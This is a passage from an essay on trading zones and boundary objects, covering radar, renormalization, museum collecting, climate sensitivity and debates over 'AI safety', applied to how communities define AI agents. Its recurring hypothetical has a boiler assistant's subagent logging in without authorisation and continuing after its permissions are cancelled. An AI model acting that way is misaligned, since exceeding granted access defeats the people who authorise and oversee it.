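The engineers' habit may also have changed quantum electrodynamics, one of the most abstract parts of physics. Before the war, this theory of how electrons and light interact kept giving infinite answers. Schwinger's 1980 lecture, published as *Tomonaga Sin-Itiro* (2008), explains one of them. The electric field around a charged object carries energy, which adds to the object's mass. The smaller the object, the greater the added mass, so for an electron with no size the added mass is infinite.

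In the late 1940s Schwinger and others dealt with this by a method called renormalization. One can write the mass that an experimenter measures as

$$m_{\text{measured}}=m_{\text{bare}}+\delta m$$

where $m_{\text{bare}}$ is the mass the electron would have without its field and $\delta m$ is what the field adds. The calculated $\delta m$ is infinite. But nobody can remove an electron's field and weigh what is left, so no experiment measures either term separately. Physicists therefore use the measured mass wherever the sum appears. They treat the electron's charge in a similar way, and the predictions for experiments come out finite.

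Galison sees the same reasoning here as in the waveguide. The number $b$ stands in for the complicated field near the plate, and the measured mass stands in for processes at energies too high to observe. In each case the physicist keeps what can be measured from a distance and puts everything else into a quantity that they don't analyze further. Schwinger made the connection himself in a passage of the lecture that Galison quotes, where he said that waveguides had taught him to isolate the aspects "that are not probed under the given experimental circumstances".

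Schwinger's testimony is good evidence about his own thinking. Galison also points to Sin-Itiro Tomonaga, who worked on radar in wartime Japan and arrived at similar ideas about electrodynamics. This parallel is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two men already thought alike before they worked on radar. Schwinger recalled in his lecture that in the 1930s each of them had half of what became a joint equation. Around 1939 both also took up the same problem about nuclear forces, and when Schwinger later read Tomonaga's paper on it, he felt as though he were looking at his own unpublished work. The war also affected the theory through microwave equipment, which made precise new measurements of atoms possible. These measurements helped prompt the postwar advances.

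Some physicists objected to renormalization. Paul Dirac, a founder of quantum theory, rejected it until his death in the 1980s. Right answers were enough for an engineer with a radar set to finish, but Dirac would not accept a theory that left its infinities unexplained.

### A trading zone with one number in it

Galison's smallest example involves mathematicians and string theorists, physicists who describe particles as tiny vibrating strings. Since the nineteenth century, mathematicians had been trying to count the curves of different types that fit on certain geometrical surfaces. For one such problem, they had found 2,875 curves of the simplest type and, by 1986, 609,250 of the second. Two Norwegian mathematicians then wrote a computer program to count the third. Around the same time, a group of string theorists announced that they could calculate such numbers by studying how strings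 scatter. Within hours, they offered the third number, the fourth, and even the tenth.

Neither group could follow the other's methods. But they could compare their results for the third type:

- Physicists: 317,206,375
- Mathematicians: 2,682,549,425

Soon afterwards the Norwegians found an error in their program, and after correcting it they got the physicists' number. Mathematicians now had to take seriously a method they couldn't understand, and the physicists realised that their theory had led them into geometry they needed to learn. Over the following years the two groups, which had started with a single number in common, wrote joint papers, held conferences, set up graduate programmes and gradually developed a shared vocabulary.

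This number was so useful because its correct value didn't depend on either group's vocabulary. That makes it a misleading model for agent boundaries. A security engineer who counts two agents in the boiler story and a lawyer who counts one also disagree about a number. But both may have applied their own definitions correctly, so recounting won't bring them closer to agreement.

### Is "trade" the right word?

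The physicists at the Rad Lab came from powerful universities and controlled the programme, while the radio engineers had much less prestige. Galison argues that groups can trade, and even influence each other, without being the equals that the word "trade" suggests. For example, the engineers' way of calculating ended up in the physicists' most admired theory. Linguists have found something similar in ordinary contact languages, where the weaker group often contributes the grammar and the stronger group the words.

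In Colombia's southern Cauca Valley, peasants descended from slaves buy goods in shops that belong to landowners. Some of the peasants believe that a banknote secretly baptised in place of a child will return to its owner and bring other money with it. The landowners think of money in the ordinary commercial way, but the two groups still trade. This shows only that unequal groups can trade, and the weaker side may still get poor terms. That mattered less at the Rad Lab than it might elsewhere, because the physicists and engineers both wanted the radar to work.

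A second objection is that no culture is pure, so it makes little sense to speak of two cultures meeting. Galison answers that groups need only be fairly stable. A person remains recognisable as their cells change, and a university can remain the same institution after it stops being a seminary. Galison accepts that the idea of a trading zone applies only where a group's practices, values and standards tend to go together. Lord Kelvin, for instance, was neither an experimenter nor a theorist in the modern sense, so it would be a mistake to look for a trading zone between his experimental and theoretical work.

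Critics also say that "pidgin" is only a metaphor. In the same symposium, the historian Jeff Hughes called it "overstretched". Galison responds by asking why programming languages and algebra should count as languages if the shared notation of physicists and engineers doesn't. Circuit diagrams, like sentences, combine symbols according to rules. This is a fair defence of the word "language", but it doesn't settle whether scientific contact languages develop as spoken ones do. Unless they do, the comparison is only a helpful image. Galison does offer one testable idea. Some linguists think a pidgin is more likely to last when three or more languages meet, because no single group can then absorb it. He suggests, while admitting that he is speculating, that this may have helped the wartime laboratories, where theorists, experimenters and several kinds of engineer worked together. If he is right,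 a shared vocabulary could be more likely to last when three communities, rather than two, have a stake in the word "agent".

The philosopher of science Alan Chalmers raises the symposium's most serious doubt about the comparison with trade. He points out that traders in a market can have entirely different purposes, while scientists in a laboratory presumably see themselves as contributing to a common enterprise. The Rad Lab's staff may have disagreed about what a circuit diagram represented, but they all wanted to detect enemy aircraft. Calling their work "trade" therefore understates how much they had in common. An AI developer and the lawyer suing it can't count on having such a shared aim.

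### Forced trade and lasting differences

Harry Collins, Robert Evans and Michael Gorman (2007), in *Trading Zones and Interactional Expertise*, gave power a larger role in the theory. They reserved the term "trading zone" for cases in which groups manage to communicate despite serious difficulty. They sorted these cases by whether the groups cooperate freely or one coerces the other, and by whether the groups end up with a single culture or remain distinct.

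| | The groups remain distinct | The groups come to share one culture |
|---|---|---|
| **They cooperate** | *Fractionated*: they share an object, or some people learn to speak the other group's language | *Interlanguage*: they build a new language together, as in biochemistry |
| **One coerces the other** | *Enforced*: the stronger group makes the weaker one take part, as with galley slaves | *Subversive*: the stronger group's language and practices replace the weaker one's |

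The physicists and engineers at MIT were moving towards an interlanguage. The war put both groups under pressure, but neither simply dictated to the other. Galison doubts that coercion is ever entirely one-sided, since even slaveholding societies changed through contact with the people they enslaved.

As the typology reminds us, one group may have imposed a shared procedure on the others. Suppose a large cloud company requires every developer on its platform to register each subagent as a separate agent. They might all comply within a month, and anyone who saw only the company's logs could mistake compliance in this enforced trading zone for agreement.

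Fractionated zones are the least demanding kind, since they don't require a new language or a powerful group to impose one. Some rely on boundary objects, and others on people who can speak to both sides.

### Can someone learn the language without the work?

In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, Collins and Evans distinguished two kinds of expertise. People with *contributory expertise* can do a field's work, while people with *interactional expertise* can discuss it fluently with practitioners but can't do it themselves. Collins's main example is himself, a sociologist who spent decades among physicists searching for gravitational waves. He couldn't do their calculations or help build their detectors, but he could talk with them about their work and, he thought, make reasonable technical judgements about it.

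Collins tested this with an imitation game, described in *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016). One gravitational-wave physicist set seven technical questions, and a second answered them, as did Collins. Nine more physicists then read the answers without the names and tried to identify Collins. Seven couldn't decide, and the other two picked him as the real physicist.

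In 2015, after several years of much less contact with the field, Collins took a harder test. Experts and outsiders answered eight new questions, and judges scored each answer from one to four, for a maximum of 32. The judges who worked on gravitational waves gave Collins 25 points. Three physicists from the field averaged 27. Three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department averaged 19, not much more than two social scientists who knew Collins's research, who averaged 17. When two other social scientists judged the answers, they gave every group between 17 and 20 points, so they couldn't tell the experts from the rest.

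The test involved only one unusually dedicated person and a handful of judges, and its questions asked for explanations in words, which should favor Collins. Still, the gap between him and the astronomers is striking, because they had far more training in physics. He had spent far more time talking with this particular group, so the test supports his claim that a general scientific education is no substitute for contact with a specialty. A computer scientist who has never worked with security engineers might be in a similar position to the astronomers.

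The second test also showed how this kind of expertise fades. One question was why it would help to put a detector underground. Collins thought he had answered correctly and the physicists had all got it wrong. When he asked around, he found that his answer had been right ten years earlier, but opinion in the field had changed without his noticing. He minded losing touch with the people even more. He had saved the emails from two days of discussion, and he roughly knew only 20 of the 45 physicists who wrote them. When he didn't know the writer, he often couldn't tell how seriously to take an email. He could catch up on a technical point in a short conversation, but it takes years to learn whose judgement to trust.

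*On interactional expertise*, a critique of Collins's theory, objects that he extends the category too far, putting activists, journalists and some science administrators on the same level as sociologists like himself. The critique has a point if a passing knowledge of a field is enough to qualify, but few people would pass Collins's own tests. Galison accepts the basic idea and fits it into his own theory. Physicists already use a simplified language without equations when they chat over lunch or explain their work to engineers, and Galison thinks Collins had become fluent in it.

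### What did the radar case depend on?

The Rad Lab had urgency and money that few collaborations have. London was being bombed, which gave the staff a reason to set aside disagreements that could have occupied them for years in peacetime. By the end of the war the United States had spent almost $3 billion on radar, and the laboratory employed 3,900 people. Lenfle and Söderlund (2019), in *Large-Scale Innovative Projects as Temporary Trading Zones*, count 20 universities and 40 companies among the participants.

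Lenfle and Söderlund emphasize the shared building. They contrast it with the Time Projection Chamber, a particle detector that physicists developed between 1974 and 1985 while working at several sites. They blame the distance for the project's coordination problems, and its manager wrote afterwards that next time they should "build a circus tent to house everyone". But the projects also differed in period, purpose and urgency, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the building. Schwinger's habit of working at night suggests that not everyone had to work side by side. The theorists and experimenters who debated the electron's mass also did so largely by post.

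The only condition that the electron, radar and geometry cases share is that a result could visibly go wrong. An electron bent by a certain amount, a radar set either detected an aircraft or missed it, and the two counts of curves either matched or didn't. Each group could see that something was wrong without accepting the other's explanation. These cases can't prove that such a test is necessary, because one historian chose all three to illustrate his theory, and another example suggests that it isn't. Boyd Fuller studied disputes over water in the Florida Everglades, where regulators, tribal groups, environmentalists and farming interests had irreconcilable values and some early meetings "exploded". They eventually negotiated over a limited set of recommendations for managing the water, while keeping their values. Galison cites this study with approval, but says that nobody yet understands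 why this approach works in some disputes and not in others.

No instrument will show whether the boiler assistant and its subagent are one agent or two. But a shared procedure for identifying subagents could fail as visibly as a radar set. For example, the subagent might keep logging in after an engineer cancelled its permissions, or the log might not record who started it.

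## How can one object serve communities that understand it differently?

From 1908, a zoology museum in California relied on a shared procedure for recording animals, although the people who followed it cared about the animals for very different reasons. Star and Griesemer developed the idea of a boundary object from this case. The museum case resembles the situation around AI agents more closely than the radar laboratory does, because many of the people involved worked far apart and few needed to learn one another's trade.

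### What did everyone want from the museum?

Annie Alexander, heir to a Hawaiian shipping and sugar fortune, founded the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at the University of California, Berkeley. She paid for the building and the salaries, and approved the museum's spending in minute detail. She was an amateur naturalist who went on long collecting trips and gave the museum more than 20,000 specimens. She saw California's wildlife disappearing and wanted a careful record of it, but scientific theory didn't much concern her.

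It did concern the first director, Joseph Grinnell. Darwin had argued that natural selection adapts animals to their environment, but had said little about how the environment changes. Grinnell thought these changes drove natural selection. To study them, he needed to know which species lived together in a particular place, at the same season and time of day, and how this changed over decades or even centuries. That was far more information than one person could collect.

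The amateur collectors enjoyed the expeditions and wanted scientists to take their conservation work seriously. The university's administrators wanted prestige and funding. The university's president upset Alexander by praising the museum in terms of the money she had spent, and Grinnell consoled her by writing that such men "don't know any better".

Many trappers cared little about science or conservation and wanted to be paid. In 1911 Alexander complained that it was almost impossible to get a trapper to kill an animal "without whacking him on the head", and two of the skulls she was sending were broken. She kept the trapper on anyway, hoping he would catch a panther.

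### Rules for a camping trip

Grinnell gave these people rules for collecting, without trying to turn them into biologists. They had to record each animal's habitat and time of capture in a notebook with a standard format, and give the exact location, including altitude and county. They had to number everything from one expedition in a single series, including skins, nests and animals killed on the road. They also had to write full notes, even about things that seemed unimportant, because nobody could tell what later researchers would need.

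The rules had to be strict, because an animal without a label was nearly useless to Grinnell. But they couldn't be so demanding that they spoiled the trip, which was already hard. One morning in March 1911, Alexander's companion Louise Kellogg found two voles in 21 traps, and discovered that larger animals had robbed some of her other traps.

Grinnell and his colleagues used the records to draw ecological conclusions. They listed the species found in an area, mapped where each one lived, and looked for groups of species whose ranges ended in the same places. On separate maps, they plotted conditions such as temperature and rainfall. They then laid one kind of map over the other to see which conditions changed where the ranges ended. If several species disappeared along a line where rainfall also dropped, for example, rainfall might have limited their ranges.

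A collector could supply the data without having heard of Grinnell's theory, or while thinking it was wrong. Star and Griesemer explain that the rules covered only how to collect, so people could disagree about why. They call this *methods standardisation* and think it was one of two things that made the museum succeed.

### Four types of boundary object

The other was the use of boundary objects. Grinnell designed the collecting rules deliberately, but Star and Griesemer think that boundary objects emerged from the work without any one person planning them. They describe four types, and say that there may be more:

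- A *repository* is a collection with a standard index, such as the museum's store of specimens. Someone studying migration and someone studying bones can each take what they need without discussing their purposes.
- An *ideal type* is a description that leaves out local details, so that it fits many cases roughly and none exactly. The concept of a species is an example. No individual gopher matches it in every respect, but a collector and a theorist can both use the name.
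- *Coincident boundaries* are outlines that groups share but fill in differently. The amateurs' maps of California showed campsites and trails. The biologists' maps had the same outline, but with shaded "life zones" inside it.
- A *standardised form* is a template that people in different places fill in the same way, such as the one that collectors completed for each animal. Someone who has never met the collector can then compare the record with others.

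A shared agent boundary would be of the third type. The researcher, the engineer and the lawyer would all draw the same line around the boiler assistant, then describe what was inside in their own terms. But the museum had an advantage, since nobody there needed to argue about where California's border ran. Whyte and Lobo (2010) point out that the museum was trying to preserve an existing reality, while engineers and designers create a future one. People who build agents are deciding where the boundary goes as they map it. A standardised form would require less agreement, because everyone could record which program started which, and with whose permission, before deciding how many agents that makes.

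The museum's participants also agreed on more than Star and Griesemer's best-known sentence, that cooperation doesn't require consensus, might suggest. Star and Griesemer report that many participants wanted to preserve California's nature, and that the museum could pay those who didn't. So it's safer to conclude that people can cooperate without a common theory if they have a common aim or a reason to accept payment. Star and Griesemer also acknowledge that their story has a managerial bias, because their evidence comes mainly from Grinnell's and Alexander's letters and papers. As a result, we know much less about what the trappers thought of the rules than about what Alexander thought of the trappers.

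### When flexibility isn't enough

Star and Griesemer mention another case in which two groups valued the same objects for different reasons. Palaeontologists on an expedition to Mongolia wanted fossils that local people used in geomancy, a practice of reading signs in the land, and sometimes dissolved in liquid to drink. The fossils were at least as open to interpretation as a Californian gopher, but the fossil beds were sacred and well guarded against the palaeontologists. The two groups had no shared task that the fossils could help with.

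The fossils were not a boundary object by the test in Star's 2010 article, because no shared work depended on them. *The Boundaries of Boundary Objects*, an online guide to the concept, stresses that people with different interests must need particular information from each other to get a job done.

Star's other condition, movement between loose and precise uses, is easier to see in the museum. In shared use, a collecting form was just a record of an animal. Grinnell used it as a point on a map of a species' range, while the collector saw it as a contribution to saving California. If Grinnell had found that he couldn't interpret the records without knowing the slope of the ground, he could have added a line to the form, and the next collectors would have recorded slopes. One group's precise need would have changed the shared form, and through it the work of the others.

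Trompette and Vinck's *Regreso sobre la noción de objeto frontera* traces how writers used the idea of a boundary object after 1989. Many kept the object's flexibility but neglected its infrastructure, meaning the conventions and standards that it carries with it. Some seemed to think that calling something a boundary object spared them from explaining how people used it. Trompette and Vinck note that infrastructure is normally invisible and tends to be noticed when it fails. This suggests a practical test. If a concept coordinates work between groups, then when one group stops using it, someone in another group should be unable to finish a job.

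### How do shared objects become standards?

*Boundary Objects (cont'd.)*, from the same guide, summarises Geoffrey Bowker and Star's account of how objects become familiar, from their book *Sorting Things Out*. A community has *naturalised* an object when its members use it routinely and take its function for granted. On this account, a boundary object is one that no single community has fully naturalised.

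Naturalisation can help methods spread and last. Several other American museums adopted Grinnell's methods, and Berkeley was still teaching them half a century after his death, though staff by then considered them quaint and too fussy. But a form that everyone takes for granted is hard to question. Star's 2010 article describes how administrators and regulators often try to turn a boundary object into a standard by making its loose common version match the precise local ones. Whatever doesn't fit goes into a residual category such as "other" or "none of the above". The people left in these categories may eventually form a community and create their own boundary objects.

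Suppose a registry of AI agents has one field for the user each agent acts for. That works for the boiler assistant, but not for a subagent that handles requests from forty households at once. Whoever registers the subagent will have to leave the field blank or pick one household. If most agents come to work this way, the "other" category will contain most of the cases that matter.

Standards can exclude people as well as cases. Grinnell insisted that an ordinary clerk couldn't be trusted to write specimen labels, let alone a "25-cent-an-hour" girl. He may have been right that they would make errors, but his rule also determined whose descriptions counted.

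Critics have emphasized power more than Star and Griesemer did. According to the summary in doc.surf's *boundary object*, the information scientist Isto Huvila studied archaeological reports and concluded that creating a boundary object always expresses some group's dominance to some degree. According to the same summary, Kimble, Grenier and Goglio-Primard (2010) think the usual account is too mechanical and neglects the motives of the people who choose the object. Some dominance is easy to see at Berkeley, where Grinnell wrote the rules and Alexander controlled the money.

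Huvila's "always" is hard to test, because any group that has ever influenced a form could count as dominating it. The collectors also got much of what they wanted, and Grinnell kept the rules simple because he depended on the collectors. But Star and Griesemer go too far the other way when they write that protocols are "sure to fail" if they merely impose one group's vision. A cloud company that can shut developers out of its platform could keep an unpopular protocol in use for years. It therefore matters who can change a shared form, and whether the people who fill it in could refuse.

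### Gaps in language, meaning and interest

The management scholar Paul Carlile offers a way to tell which disagreements a shared object can resolve. In *A Pragmatic View of Knowledge and Boundaries* (2002), he describes how four departments of a company worked together on a mass-produced product. He argues that knowledge is "invested" in people's work, so they have a stake in what they already know, and a change that helps another department may harm their own interests. His later paper, *Transferring, Translating and Transforming*, distinguishes three kinds of gap between groups, each harder to bridge than the one before.

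A *syntactic* gap exists when groups lack a common language or format. In the boiler story, the database's log may have no field for a subagent's identifier. Someone can fix this by adding one.

A *semantic* gap exists when communities use the same words but understand them differently. The developer and the user's lawyer both approved a contract about "the agent", but only the lawyer thought the term included the subagent. They need to discover the difference and explain their meanings to each other.

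A *pragmatic* gap exists when two communities' interests conflict. Suppose the developer now understands exactly what the lawyer means by "the agent", but objects to including the subagent because the developer may then have to pay for the unauthorised login. A clearer definition won't remove this objection, and may strengthen it by making the cost clearer. To resolve this, the two sides have to negotiate, and at least one may have to change how it works.

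Carlile (2004), in *The Dynamics of Firm Knowledge and Competitive Advantage*, describes what happens when a company treats a pragmatic gap as a simpler one. In the early 1990s, General Electric began selling jet engines at cost and making its money from servicing them. The engines therefore had to be easy to service, so maintenance staff gained a say in their design and could sometimes press the engineers to change it. Pratt & Whitney, a rival, also recognised the importance of servicing and bought service companies, but it didn't reorganise its own design work around them. It made money servicing General Electric's engines and mostly lost money servicing its own. General Electric became the dominant manufacturer within about a decade. Many things affect a company's success, so the case can't prove Carlile's theory, but a difference in prices alone would not easily explain why General Electric's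 engines were more profitable to service.

Beth Bechky's factory study, *Sharing Meaning Across Occupational Communities* (2003), is about the middle kind of gap. Engineers, technicians and assemblers worked on the same product but often misunderstood one another. Bechky traced this to differences in language, in where they worked and in how they thought of the product. Passing information along wasn't enough, but they made progress and came to understand the product better when someone offered a solution that brought out these differences and gave both sides something in common to refer to.

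A lawyer and a security engineer could try the same thing with the boiler assistant instead of exchanging definitions. The engineer could cancel the assistant's permissions while the lawyer watched the log. If the subagent kept working, they would both see that "the agent" in the contract and "the agent" in the access policy were different things, though they would still have to decide who pays.

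### Can it help to be vague?

The historian Ilana Löwy argued in 1992 that loose concepts can help a young field grow. Her example was the "immunological self", the idea that the immune system distinguishes the body's own material from everything else. Biologists and doctors could work with this idea before anyone had defined it precisely, and its vagueness made it easier for them to form alliances. If the first immunologists had insisted on an exact definition, they might have chosen a bad one and driven away people whose work later proved useful.

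This supports the view in *A World in which AI Evaluates AI* that ambiguity has been productive for AI safety, but historians study immunology partly because it succeeded. Many other fields may have begun with equally vague ideas and disappeared, and without knowing about those, we can't tell how much the vagueness helped. Immunologists also had patients and experiments, so a doctor who used the concept badly could find out.

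### Is "AI safety" a boundary object?

*Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) argues that the word "safety" lets different communities collaborate even though they understand it differently. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights treated safety as preventing unintended harm, including discrimination, through measures such as independent audits. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, mainly concerned mass casualties and very large financial damage. A model could meet either standard and fail the other. Wang wants people to keep arguing about what safety means, as US Vice President Kamala Harris did at the UK's 2023 AI safety summit when she asked whether an abusive partner's deepfake photographs were "existential" for the woman they threatened.

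These examples show that the term is flexible, but that is only the first of Star's conditions. Wang's best evidence of shared work is Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023. Under the heading of safety, it covered civil rights, jobs, biosecurity and foreign actors' training of AI models. But specialists can contribute to the same document without using one another's results. A lawyer working on housing discrimination didn't need to know what the biosecurity experts meant by "safe". One part of the order did resemble the museum's forms, because it required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, and both sides had a use for the reports. That requirement ended when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but people went on talking about AI safety much as before.

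The movement between common and precise meanings is also weak. Safety engineers have an exact meaning for "safety". *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) defines a safety claim as a claim that a system will avoid losses in every state of the system and its environment that the analysis foresees. It distinguishes this from risk management, which only tries to keep the probability of a loss below a tolerable level. Safety in the engineers' sense belongs to a whole system in use, including the people and organisations around it, so calling a bare model safe makes little sense, just as one can't say whether a brake pad is safe without knowing what vehicle it is for. Yet the paper has to urge AI researchers to "reimagine" safety along these lines, which suggests that the engineers' precise meaning has had little effect on the common one.

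Even safety specialists don't all use this definition. Wang describes conventional safety science as reducing risk to an acceptable level, the approach that *Unsafe at any AUC* contrasts with its own.

Within a single community, people do plenty of joint work under the term "AI safety". *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues of the AI safety community with roots in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Its members share a jargon and coordinate through online forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. Ahmed and colleagues warn that such a close-knit group may become an intellectual monoculture. In Bowker and Star's terms, this community seems to have naturalised "AI safety". When outsiders use the phrase for discrimination or labour conditions, members may think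 they are misusing it and not recognise a second legitimate use.

*Whose Safety?* (2026) found that AI safety research grew from 0.5% to 6.4% of accepted papers over six years, overtaking AI ethics, and that none of the 2,182 safety papers named Black or African-diaspora communities. This must be partly because many safety papers are about training methods or the insides of models and name no community at all. Still, if concerns about who gets hurt were passing from ethics into safety through the shared word, one would expect at least a handful of these papers to mention a group that ethics researchers have discussed for years.

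Sharing a word can also harm groups that don't work together. In March 2024, Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* reported a dispute about whether the term should cover social harms. Alondra Nelson, who led the work on the White House blueprint, had argued that making advanced AI safe includes protecting human rights and democracy. Others feared that the wider meaning would discredit them. After Google's Gemini model produced pictures of America's founding fathers as Black, some advocates worried that the ridicule would damage the whole AI safety movement, including people who had nothing to do with image generators.

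Different communities therefore mostly share the term "AI safety", which is a working concept only within a single community. Related terms have similar problems. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that "AI security" can mean protecting AI systems from hackers or protecting a country from the effects of advanced AI, and that "control" can mean steering AI in general or a specific set of safeguards. It proposes a standard taxonomy and ranks this ninth for cost-effectiveness among its priorities. A good taxonomy would close some of Carlile's syntactic and semantic gaps, but it couldn't settle whether a funder's next grant should go to biosecurity or to fairness. People who expect to lose money under a definition have a reason to reject it, however clear it is.

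A more promising candidate is the *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. A comment on the LessWrong forum post *toward safety case inspired basic research* suggests using safety cases to combine technical approaches that have developed mostly in isolation. For the boiler assistant, a researcher might supply tests of how the model behaves when it finds a password, and a security engineer might supply evidence that the scaffold blocks unauthorised logins. A regulator could reject the case if either part was missing, so each contributor would depend on the others. The contributors would also have to write down early whether the system they were vouching for included the subagent.

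## Which climate science concepts were shared, and which stayed divided?

Climate research involves communities that have never worked in one place or toward a single urgent goal. Modellers simulate the atmosphere, field scientists measure it, and economists and diplomats use the results to argue about who should cut emissions. These communities have used some shared terms to coordinate their work since the 1970s, but "climate change" still has two official definitions.

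### Formulas for clouds

A climate model divides the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid. Guillemot explains in *Climate Models* that the program calculates temperature, pressure, wind, humidity and other quantities for each cell at each time step.

A cell is usually much larger than a cloud, so most models can't simulate clouds directly. Modellers instead use a *parameterisation*, which Jakob (2010) describes as a way to represent processes too small for the grid as a function of variables that the model does calculate. One well-known formula estimates the share of a cell that cloud covers:

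$$C=1-\sqrt{\frac{1-h}{1-h_0}}$$

Here $h$ is the cell's average relative humidity and $h_0$ is the humidity at which cloud first appears. If $h_0$ is 0.8 and $h$ is 0.95, then $C$ is 1 − √(0.05/0.2), or 0.5, and cloud covers half the cell. Modellers can't get the value of $h_0$ from theory alone. They need measurements for constants like this one, which gives them a reason to talk to people who send instruments into clouds.

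Sometimes a measurement changes the formula itself. Tjernström (2013), in *Why modellers should care about field projects*, gives an example from the Arctic Ocean. Scientists had almost no detailed observations of clouds there until an expedition spent a year on the ice from 1997. Models at the time typically calculated the proportions of liquid and ice in a cloud from temperature alone, and below about −20 °C they made it all ice. The expedition found liquid water in much colder clouds.

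The error mattered because clouds that contain liquid send more heat down to the surface. In a cloud with both, the ice crystals also grow by taking water from the liquid droplets and then fall, so a model that turns the whole cloud to ice soon loses the cloud. The European weather centre adjusted its formula, and later replaced it with a scheme that forecasts liquid and ice separately. The new scheme still produced too little liquid in the coldest clouds.

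Modellers and field scientists don't usually get this much from each other. For *Credulous Modellers and Suspicious Experimentalists?*, Sundberg (2006) observed staff in the meteorology department at Stockholm University and recorded 19 interviews in 2003. Very few of the researchers did both kinds of work, since each takes a long time to learn. One modeller said the two groups usually met because modellers wanted data, and that field scientists seldom asked them for anything.

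The field scientists needed the models when they applied for money. Many of their grant proposals pointed to missing detail in simulation models, especially climate models, and promised to help supply it. But the measurements that interested them often didn't suit the modellers. A modeller may want simple, standard readings from many places, while a field scientist would rather use an advanced instrument to study one process closely. Someone also has to convert the raw readings into quantities a model uses. The field scientists regarded this as boring routine work and gave it to technicians or doctoral students when they could. Modellers tended to see field scientists as support staff, a role the field scientists had not accepted.

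A parameterisation could therefore help both groups without connecting their work. Modellers had a formula they could run and field scientists had a reason for an expedition, but the expedition's results might never be used to improve the formula. Tjernström describes the danger as a "self-playing piano", in which field projects produce knowledge that is used only to justify more field projects. He worked in the department that Sundberg had studied, so his complaint isn't evidence that the problem is general, only that someone who knew both kinds of work still saw the gap a decade later.

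The two groups also disagreed about what counts as a failed test. One modeller showed Sundberg a simulated curve plotted with an observed one. He thought they agreed, but said a field scientist would think they didn't, because the curves weren't identical. Several modellers told her that a single set of contrary data is enough to refute a model, but in practice they didn't discard models for that reason and were more likely to question the measurements or the grid size.

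They had some good reasons. An instrument beside a busy road records the pollution at that spot, while the model gives an average for a cell perhaps a kilometre across. Still, this makes it much harder to learn from a mismatch than it was at the Radiation Laboratory, where physicists and engineers could all see whether a radar set had detected an aircraft.

### How did old weather records become shared data?

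*A Vast Machine* (Edwards, 2010) traces how scientists built the climate record that all these groups now use. Weather forecasting and climatology separated in the nineteenth century and developed their own traditions and even their own data sources. Climate modelling began to bring them back together in the 1960s, because modelling the whole planet requires global data. The World Weather Watch, an international system for observing and forecasting, started in the same decade.

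Old records were harder to share. If a weather station moved from a city roof to a cooler airfield, its thermometer would show a drop in temperature unrelated to the climate. From the 1970s, scientists went back through the history of the observing system, often down to individual measurements. They looked for relocated stations, changed instruments and faked logbooks, then used statistical models to adjust for them.

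Edwards concludes that "without models, there are no data" for the global climate. Scientists need a model to correct and combine thousands of readings from different instruments and places into a global temperature. So the familiar division between modellers with theories and observers with facts doesn't fit climate science well.

Records of AI agents could need similar repairs. In 2035 a court might want to know how many agents a company was running in 2026. The company's logs would be of little use if one system had counted every subagent, another had counted only the assistants that started them, and nobody had recorded which method each system used.

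Modellers also had to make their own results comparable. If one group doubles the carbon dioxide in its simulation and another triples it, nobody can tell how much of the difference in the results comes from the models. In 1990 the World Climate Research Programme approved a project in which most modelling groups simulated the same period under the same conditions. A successor, the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, began in 1995 with models that joined the atmosphere to the ocean. According to Guillemot, it had grown from fewer than 20 models to more than 100 by its sixth round, which involved 49 groups. Since 2007 its organisers have timed the work to fit the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research for governments.

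In *Credibility via Coupling*, Mayernik says such comparisons build confidence in climate modelling as a whole, so that less depends on the credibility of any single model. That confidence can go too far because, as Guillemot notes, modelling groups exchange ideas and computer code, and a result that appears in many models may come from an error they share. Free access to the project's results has also created a large group of users who treat the models as black boxes. They have the same files as everyone else but lack the developers' knowledge of where a model is weak.

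### One number for the climate

Climate sensitivity is the concept that has travelled best between these communities. It is the amount by which the Earth's average surface temperature would eventually rise if the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubled. Each doubling has roughly the same effect, so one can estimate the warming from any other increase as

$$\Delta T = S\,\log_2\frac{C}{C_0}$$

where $S$ is the climate sensitivity, $C_0$ is the original concentration of carbon dioxide and $C$ is the new one. If the concentration rises by half, the logarithm is about 0.58. With a sensitivity of 3 °C the planet would eventually warm by about 1.8 °C, and with 4.5 °C by about 2.6 °C. A finance minister can follow this without knowing how a model handles clouds.

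The usual range goes back to the National Research Council's *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (1979), often called the Charney report after the meteorologist who led it. Its estimate was "near 3°C with a probable error of ± 1.5°C". The more realistic models of the time had given between 2 and 3.5 °C, and the group widened this to allow for what the models might have wrong. A follow-up panel of the National Academies found no results that called for a substantial revision. Later assessments gave these figures:

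| Year | Assessment | Range | Best estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Charney report | 1.5–4.5 °C | 3 °C |
| 1990 | First IPCC report | 1.5–4.5 °C | 2.5 °C |
| 1995 | Second IPCC report | 1.5–4.5 °C | 2.5 °C |
| 2001 | Third IPCC report | 1.5–4.5 °C | None |
| 2007 | Fourth IPCC report | 2–4.5 °C | 3 °C |
| 2013 | Fifth IPCC report | 1.5–4.5 °C | None |
| 2021 | Sixth IPCC report | 2.5–4 °C | 3 °C |

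By 1998, the estimated range for climate sensitivity had not changed for almost 20 years. *Anchoring Devices in Science for Policy*, published that year by van der Sluijs, van Eijndhoven, Shackley and Wynne, explained this by arguing that the range acted as an anchor, holding scientists and policymakers together while the meaning of climate sensitivity changed. The paper also argued that the concept's imprecision helped it survive in such different settings.

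Lahn's *Boundary Objects* summarises how the meaning of climate sensitivity shifted. Modellers first used it to compare their programs, by doubling the carbon dioxide in each and seeing how much warming resulted. Assessment reports then used it as shorthand for how much warming to expect. When the IPCC's chair, Bert Bolin, addressed the first conference of the UN climate convention in 1995, the range of climate sensitivity was one of his main messages. By then people were treating it as a measurable property of the Earth. Policymakers' interest gave scientists a new reason to measure it more precisely.

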